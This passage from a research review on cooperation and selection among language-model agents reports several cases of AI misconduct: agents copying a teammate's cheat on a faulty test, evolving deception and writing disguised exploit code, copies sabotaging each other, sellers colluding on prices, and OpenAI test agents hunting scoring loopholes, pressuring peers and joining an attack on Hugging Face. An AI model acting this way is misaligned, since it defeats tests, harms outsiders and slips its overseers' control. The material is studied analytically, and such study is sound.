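|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
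| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral version shows that rewriting can look like selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points even though nothing favoured accurate agents, but with ten runs that rise could be chance. Without this comparison, a reader would credit selection with the whole increase from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. Accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the neutral version. The evidence for selection is even stronger in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell to 10%. In eight of its ten runs, all the surviving prompts descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version.

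The model makes more mistakes when it writes less, and the surviving prompts in the token market contained instructions such as "no reasoning, no steps shown". Nobody rewarded the wrong answers themselves. By Boudry's standard this would still count as breeding, because people wrote the market's rules. But it shows that breeders can get a trait they didn't choose if it comes with one they select for.

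The agents never interacted, and one agent's wrong answer did not harm the others, so this was not a cooperation game. The result still matters for cooperation because selection could also change how helpful agents are to each other as a side effect. For example, if generous agents happened to write longer messages, a charge for tokens could remove them even though generosity itself was not penalized.

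Competition can also change an agent without replacing it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed in 50 scenarios, and each revised its behaviour based on its own results. They became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still succeed. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the agents did not learn, and only the mix of prompts changed.

### Cheating that spreads by example

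Behaviour can also spread when nobody selects agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that treated test inputs as special cases and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, the models' weights stayed fixed and no agent left copies of itself.

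In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared with every OpenAI model in the study and with two open models. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

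This is only partly like payoff-biased imitation. Agents copied a cheat more often when it had succeeded. For example, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that received no information about acceptance. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may act as permission, and that it also shows the agent a method that works.

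Honest work spread less readily than cheating. In a separate test, no agents cheated when the shared record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Explicit warnings worked better. When honest agents in the networks warned others about the test and the rule, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

But the agents passed on little of this cheating. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating therefore spread quickly within a task but mostly didn't outlast it, so selection would have had little to act on. That could change if developers trained new models on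 the shared record.

The agents that cheat in Vaid's experiment are not defectors in the donation game either, since passing a faulty test takes nothing from a teammate. The experiment is relevant to cooperation because most of the theory assumes that behaviour spreads because of its payoff. If agents also copy what they see others do, defection could spread faster than expected from its payoff alone.

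### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they let different things evolve:

| Experiment | What passes to later agents | Where new variants come from | What decides which spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | The survivors' written strategies | New agents rewrite them | The richest half survives |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | One of three attitudes, each with a fixed set of strategies | Nowhere, after the start | Payoffs, through the Moran process |
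| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and prompt | Rare random switches between existing options | Users compare payoffs with a random peer |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The system prompt | Claude rewrites it | Profit and bankruptcy |
| Vaid | Very little | Agents write new code | Agents copy what they see |

In the cooperation games, cooperation generally fared better when players could respond to individual defectors. Zúñiga Bolívar's strategies faced the same partner for 1,000 rounds, and cooperators usually won unless errors made their partners' behaviour hard to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes's donors could see part of a recipient's record. When they could see only one round back instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. Players in Willis and colleagues' groups could neither identify defectors nor refuse to help them without hurting everyone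 else. This pattern fits the theory of reciprocity, but that is only an interpretation, because the experiments also used different models, payoffs and numbers of rounds.

The experiments also differ in whether new strategies can appear. Zúñiga Bolívar's populations could not produce a strategy that was missing at the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether cooperation would survive a new kind of exploiter. In the theory of repeated games, cooperation eventually collapses because such exploiters appear. Vallinder and Hughes's agents could invent new strategies, but ten generations is a short time for a successful exploiter to appear and spread.

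All three cooperation experiments also copied agents according to what they earned when playing with different agents, not with their own copies. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, groups of only group-minded Claude or GPT strategies achieved high welfare at every group size, while groups with mostly selfish strategies did worse at larger sizes. A developer choosing between whole groups would therefore probably keep the group-minded versions of these two models, although users copying each other in groups of 64 mostly ended up with selfish ones.

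Even the scale of the payoffs can affect the results. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although in theory the game stays the same. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. A prompt that increases cooperation in one experiment might therefore reduce it in another where the same game's payoffs are scaled differently.

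These experiments selected among prompts, attitudes and written strategies without retraining any model, so the selection resembles users choosing between existing assistants more than developers producing new ones. Most of the experiments also gave agents no formal way to protect cooperation, such as contracts or mediators. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that selection can favour cooperation much more strongly when agents have such tools.

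## Experiments that give language-model agents a mechanism for cooperation

In theory, arrangements such as repeated meetings and public records can make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish player. In *CoopEval*, researchers tried four such arrangements on language models. Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. The models played four games:

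- **Prisoner's dilemma:** equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.
- **Public goods:** three players, where each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more, while the other decides whether to share the returns.

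When they played each game only once, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about a fifth of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other games.

### Four mechanisms

Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again and saw their last three rounds. With b = 2 and c = 1, that chance exceeds both the 1/2 needed for tit-for-tat to resist defectors and the 2/3 needed when players are unsure of their partner.

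Under *reputation*, players met new partners every round and saw each partner's recent moves. A fuller version also showed the earlier moves of that partner's past partners.

A *mediator* moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, they get the full benefit of cooperation. A player who delegates alone gets the same payoff as by defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

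A *contract* ties payments to players' moves and takes effect only if everyone signs. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes defectors pay their partner 2, a cooperator ends up with 2 and a defector with 1, whatever the partner does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, everyone voted for the proposals they approved of, and a proposal with the most votes took effect.

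The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
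| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition worked much less well in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because a player who stops contributing hurts both other players. Contracts avoid this problem because they make whoever defects pay.

Contracts may also have done best because players with a good contract don't need to predict what others will do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Models didn't all have to design a good contract, because they could vote for another player's. But contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. In a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check, GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble coordinating under contracts, though not under the other mechanisms.

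### When partners change

Cooperation fell from 59% to 32% when partners changed every round, even though players could see each other's recent moves. Part of the reason was that in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini's defected in at least half of their first moves.

A good record also did little to help a player. The models usually defected against partners who had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those with no record. Since players lacked a record only in the first round, this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over the rounds.

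Average cooperation was lower with the fuller record, at 23%, although in theory the record should help by letting players distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Most of the drop came from the trust game. When the researchers varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did better in two of five cases. It might not be harmful in general, but there is little sign that these models could use it.

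### Selection among the models

The researchers then used the replicator dynamics to calculate what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models:

| Mechanism | Gain achieved at the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

They did not calculate this for reputation, because the changing partners made it impossible to assign a payoff to each pairing of models.

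Selection removed the more cooperative GPT-4o when there was no mechanism, but mostly favoured models that could use a mechanism to cooperate with each other when one was available. A model could still gain at first by exploiting others. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen initially averaged about 1.8 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation, because contracts move points between players. That advantage disappeared as the mix of models changed.

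These calculations show that cooperation can take over a population that starts with both cooperators and defectors, but not that it could emerge among defectors alone. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. With repetition, for example, tit-for-tat players would have to make up more than a quarter of the population to do better than constant defectors. A good mediator makes it easier for cooperation to start, because players who delegate lose nothing to defectors and gain from each other.

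The replicator dynamics also assume a very large population, and selection in a smaller one can favour a different model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players with 40 units each contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, they may lose everything they kept. Within a group, whoever contributes least earns the most. A population of six forms only one group, so selection there favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than the others. When the risk of loss was 90%, these populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. At moderate and high risk, selection in a population of 30 instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

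### How far self-interest explains the results

*CoopEval* used another model to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories to find out why they cooperated. The most common reasons were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The models almost never mentioned beating their partner, disliking inequality or following a social norm. This fits the idea that they cooperated because it increased their own payoff. But the prompts had told them to maximize their own points, so the reasoning may partly repeat the instructions.

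Rational self-interest also doesn't explain why the mechanisms differed so much. *CoopEval* proves that mediators and contracts can sustain full cooperation among rational players, and that repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too if further rounds are likely enough. Yet the average gains ranged from 23% to 80%. A higher chance of another round should make cooperation more attractive, but in the prisoner's dilemma, raising it from 70% to 90% made little difference under repetition and reduced the gain from 54% to 32% under the simpler form of reputation.

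How a prompt describes the player's goal can greatly change how much a model contributes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* includes games with no risk of loss, where contributing benefits nobody. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave away an average of 18 of its 40 units. When the prompt added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, its average fell to 0.3. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average dropped from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's barely changed. The near-universal defection in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games may therefore depend partly on its instructions.

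Three of the five models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* mostly gave the right answer when asked whether contributing or keeping everything would pay more at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain some of this, but not why some models contributed when there was no risk. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the incentives changed.

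### Programs that the other player can read

Program equilibrium requires that players can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such code well enough. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones.

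Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. They could revise their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous version, and each program could read the opponent's current code. One type of agent was told to maximize its score cooperatively, another could use deception, and the third was told only to maximize its score.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

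Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and every type generally earned most against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread under the replicator dynamics:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a population of cooperative agents is stable, but so is a population of deceptive ones. Which type wins depends on the starting mix.
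- **Coin Game:** agents told only to maximize their score take over from any mixture of the three types.

They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write as programs, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions and movement. The types are defined by their prompts, so the agents in a stable "deceptive" population don't necessarily all defect.

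The programs made little use of their ability to read each other's code. They did so most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on what had happened in earlier games. The result for the prisoner's dilemma is therefore better evidence about reciprocity than about readable code.

Readable code can also be misleading. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned a program that would predict and exploit its opponent's next move. The plan included a decoy function, harmless-looking names, and comments describing the program as a slight improvement on a simple rule. An opponent would have to work out what the code does instead of trusting the names and comments.

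### Copies of the same model

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested programs that cooperate when the other program's code looks similar to their own, which could be less fragile than requiring an exact match. They had DeepSeek-V3 write ten pairs of such programs, without coordination between the two in each pair. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation.

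The similarity check may explain little of the cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Both programs in each pair came from the same model, and the researchers did not test them against defectors written to look similar.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy would be a different test, because the model would have to work out what that implies. *CoopEval* included games between copies, but its prompts described the partner only as another player. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies reached the target in every game. Groups of six Qwen3-235B copies reached it in only 2% of games, because almost all of the copies made the same mistake of not contributing in the last round.

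Neither experiment shows how a model would respond if told that its partner is a copy of itself. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the game the same and change only what the prompt says about the partner. A model might cooperate because it predicts that its copy will make the same choice, or defect because it predicts that the copy, having the same incentive to defect, will do so.

### Rewards and fines

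In groups, sanctions might do more for cooperation than reciprocity does. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 experiment in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running the same model chose a community and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Each community's contributions were increased by 60% and split equally among its members. In the community with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

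If nobody contributed or imposed fines, each agent would earn 40 tokens per round. Full cooperation would give each 52. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the community with sanctions | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
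| o3-mini (reasoning, high setting) | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |

All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation, and may reduce it. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest. *CoopEval* also found that newer models without reasoning defected in one-shot games. Differences in training other than reasoning could therefore explain why the reasoning models contributed less.

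Contributions are also a poor measure of how well a group did. At its high setting, o3-mini's contributions should have raised earnings to about 47.5 tokens, but its agents earned 37.0, less than if they had all done nothing. The difference implies heavy losses from fines, each of which removes four tokens from the group.

Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. People in the original experiment relied more on fines. Since all the agents could choose sanctions, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o's or Llama's agents would have contributed less without them.

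### Voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvested a renewable resource without being given a formula for their payoffs. They could punish each other, see how well others were doing, and propose and vote on a written norm for the group. Each run ended when the resource collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

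Gupta and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing the voting, the information about others' success, or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds with neither, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the voting. The information may have helped so little because agents who harvest too much look successful until the resource runs out.

The vote helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds on average, compared with 32 for the other two models. In the main experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outlasted the six other models when the resource grew quickly, which is further evidence against a simple link between reasoning and failure to cooperate.

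But when the resource grew quickly, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms harvested so little that agents starved. The experiment also provides little evidence about punishment by language models, because the researchers tested what happens without punishment only in simple rule-based agents. Cooperation among those agents collapsed once punishment stopped.

### Enforcement that the agents did not have to provide

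In all these experiments, the agents played for points or tokens with no value outside the game. Most prompts explained exactly how each move would affect payoffs. *CoopEval*'s prompts left out the games' names and gave the moves neutral labels, but in one response Gemini still identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Agents might behave differently in a real negotiation, where nobody lists the possible moves and it may be unclear what counts as defection.

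The experimenters also made sure that the mechanisms worked. In *CoopEval*, contract payments were automatic, mediators always followed their published rules, and records of past moves were accurate. Players paid nothing for this and couldn't escape a bad record by changing their name. The second-order free-rider problem therefore never arose for contracts. Outside an experiment, agents would need someone to verify what happened and collect the payments, and the cost could cancel some of the gain from cooperating.

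Successful cooperation can also harm outsiders. *CoopEval* warns that its mechanisms could support collusion. For example, one of its games, the traveller's dilemma, represents two sellers setting prices. Cooperation in that game means keeping prices high, and the customers who would pay those prices are not players.

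## Records of AI agents interacting in shared systems

The experiments so far gave agents a game with fixed rules and payoffs, but agents have also met in shared systems where nobody had planned for them to cooperate. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a shared message board, and some gave up their own chance of success to help others.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

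OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each had its own task, score and limited budget, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 90% of them ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

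According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for a way to get a passing score without solving the task, and any of them could use what another learned about the scoring. But some of the experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. In the donation game's terms, the cost c was that agent's remaining chance of passing, and the benefit b was the increase in the other agents' chances.

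METR describes a number of runs that ended this way but gives no total. Four agents show how much the circumstances varied:

| Agent | Its own prospects, as it saw them | Who proposed the risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49903 | Could still pass | The agent itself | It withdrew minutes before submitting |
| 53927 | Little budget left | Another agent urged it to volunteer | It agreed, and its transcript ends soon afterwards |
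| KAM1196A | Score probably lost, some budget left | It had promised, then tried to delay, and another agent pressed it | It decided to go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it did |
| EARLY | Score probably lost, a very large budget left | Others recruited it and urged it on | It agreed, with an unknown result |

The first agents volunteered on July 9, after 49903 proposed a way to learn about the scoring from agents that were about to submit their answers. A volunteer risked spoiling its own submission and couldn't use the information, because its run would be over. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic.

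Later, a coordinating agent assigned recruiters to find other agents with little budget left. KAM1196A was told in one message that it had nothing to lose and that the experiment would "save hundreds". EARLY worried about losing its chance, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Many agents mistakenly thought that the way they had seen the answer disqualified them from scoring. They therefore believed c was close to zero, so even slight concern for others could justify the sacrifice. OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they feared, and they could have passed by submitting the answer, so they gave up much more than they realized.

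Tags on the board could also be faked, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Even so, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Shared weights, shared goals or instructions

The agents may have helped each other because most were copies of one model. Kin selection doesn't directly support this explanation, because it depends on how related two agents are compared with the rest of the population, and most agents on the board were equally similar. A model might still treat its copies as extensions of itself, whatever selection favours, but experiments with another company's models suggest that shared weights aren't enough to make agents cooperate.

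Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program. They told each copy to rewrite the program in a different programming language and didn't mention the other copies. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and stopping each other's work. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The copies had the same weights but incompatible goals, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board could all benefit from the same discovery.

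A shared goal explains why the agents exchanged information, but not why an agent would give up its own run, since each had a separate score. The Southampton programs sacrificed their scores because their designers had entered them as a team and needed only one winner. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had trained its agents in a similar way, by rewarding whole teams.

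Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task. If one gives up its chance and what it learns raises the others' chances to 40%, the expected number of solved tasks rises from 1 to 1.6. The agent that gives up its chance loses reward if it is scored only on its own task, but gains reward if it is scored on the team's total. Training on team rewards could therefore teach a model to make such sacrifices, and the model might still make them in a test that scores each agent separately.

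Part of this account has support, since OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks and exchange information through a collaboration tool, and believes that the agents' improvised contact with each other grew out of that training. The post's claim that the agents also shared rewards is a guess.

A commenter on the post proposes a simpler explanation, that training taught the agents to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, including those from other agents. If so, agents should sacrifice themselves when another agent tells them to, whereas if team rewards are the cause, they should do so when they expect the group to gain enough. The record contains both patterns. KAM1196A reasoned at one point that it should "obey collective", but it also weighed its own loss against the gain to others. The first volunteers acted before there were any recruiters, and 49903 backed out of its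 own plan because the others would learn too little to justify the risk.

The best explanation for most of the sacrifices therefore seems to be that the agents shared a goal and appeared to have little to lose, while pressure from other agents persuaded the reluctant ones. These causes are hard to separate in the record because recruiters deliberately approached agents that had little to lose. To separate them, researchers would need to vary the agents' remaining budgets, instructions and similarity one at a time.

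The agents' stated reasons are also uncertain evidence. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The examples the model selected may make the agents look more altruistic or better organized than they were.

### When copies make the same choice

Identical agents can also fail together. Anthropic found that Claude agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. The theory usually starts with a few defectors among many cooperators, or the reverse, but if every agent defects at once, no cooperators remain for selection to favour.

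Anthropic had AI agents submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent sent requests up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

When groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still combined most of their work.

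These were staged experiments, although behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the one with the three programming languages. They show what groups of Claude agents can do, but not how often they do it outside a test.

### Copying on a wiki, but little influence on Moltbook

In May and June 2026, an earlier set of OpenAI agents used some small German wikis to help each other with timed research questions. A run that had reached the fourth question would write down its answers so that another run, still on the second, could prepare. Repayment can't easily explain this, because a run typically lasted about two hours and left no memory, so an agent could not return a favour later. But posting an answer took little effort, so c was probably small.

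De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. They found that agents chose each page, name or wording roughly in proportion to its share of what they could see. For example, a page that made up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing where to write. Such copying explains how the agents found each other and came to use the same terms, but not why they helped.

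This kind of copying doesn't depend on payoffs. In De Marzo and colleagues' model of usernames, each new agent builds its name from three pieces, such as "Research" or "Scout". It copies each piece from a recent name 93% of the time and otherwise invents one. No piece has any advantage, yet a few become very common. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record. This match is weaker evidence because De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% rate of invention partly to reproduce this number. The model also reproduces how use was spread across the other pieces, which is a better test. A habit can therefore become widespread among agents without helping any of them succeed.

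Some of the apparent copying may be coincidence between similar agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time independently chose the same name for their version of a project. Agents on the same wiki page often had the same task, so they might have written similar things without reading each other's work. The best evidence for copying is therefore the terms that agents coined on the wiki. When an agent had seen only "#4" used on a page to mean the fourth question, it almost always wrote "#4" too, and used the rival form "R4" just 5% of the time.

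If agents do follow what they see, whoever writes first has a lot of influence. De Marzo and colleagues warn that an outsider could steer a population of such agents by editing the page they will read next, without access to the models or their prompts. Both instructions to help and false answers could spread this way.

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, influenced each other much less. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the network when it had more than two million registered agents. The average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders emerged, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shared social memory.

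Contact between large numbers of agents is evidently not enough to make them adapt to each other. Reciprocity and reputation would work poorly among agents that ignore how others have behaved, but the study measured the topics and wording of posts, not whether agents helped those who had helped them. Moltbook's agents also had no common task, while those on the wikis could immediately use what others wrote.

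### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Anthropic also tested whether sellers would cooperate to keep prices high. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

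A simple example shows why such an agreement can last. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, every seller charges 15, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller. If n sellers split the customers equally, each earns 500/n per round. A seller who undercuts the others by a penny takes nearly the whole 500 once. If the others respond by cutting their price to 10 for good, it earns nothing after that. Keeping the price high is therefore more profitable when

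w > 1 − 1/n,

where w is again the chance of another round. Three sellers need w to be above 2/3, and eight need it above 7/8. Repeated meetings and visible records of past behaviour, which support cooperation in the theory, support a cartel in the same way. Here the customers pay 500 more per round than they would if the sellers competed fully.

Agents can also settle a conflict in a way that fails the people they work for. In several runs of the programming-language experiment, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest. The losers accepted the result and gave up the language they had been told to use. This ended the sabotage but left two of the three original instructions unfulfilled.

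About 700 agents on OpenAI's message board took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly because they hoped to find information about the scoring. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of the four main lessons in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is the difficulty of getting cooperation without collusion or conflict.

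### Whether selection produced the behaviour

A record like METR's can show that agents sacrificed their runs, but not that selection made them willing to do so. Showing selection would require evidence that cooperative agents left more copies because they cooperated. The July runs were an evaluation, and there is no sign that the helpful agents multiplied at the expense of the others. The runs also had no comparison group like the one in Vaid's controlled study of cheating, where some agents saw a teammate cheat and others did not.

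The clearest selection came afterwards, from people at OpenAI. By July 23 they had shut down nearly all work that used the research model, and on July 25 they stopped training and running the model and those derived from it. This removed the whole lineage, including any copies that had refused to join the attack. In a breeder setting, the behaviour of some copies can therefore determine whether any of them keep running.

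OpenAI's training records come closer to showing selection for cooperation. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared systems, and others used them to exchange answers. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

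Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so rewards for shared answers could explain the rise. The models' growing ability could also explain part of it. Separating the two effects would require a comparable run in which sharing answers earned no reward. Even a clear result would not explain why some agents gave up their own scores, because an agent that trades answers can improve its score.
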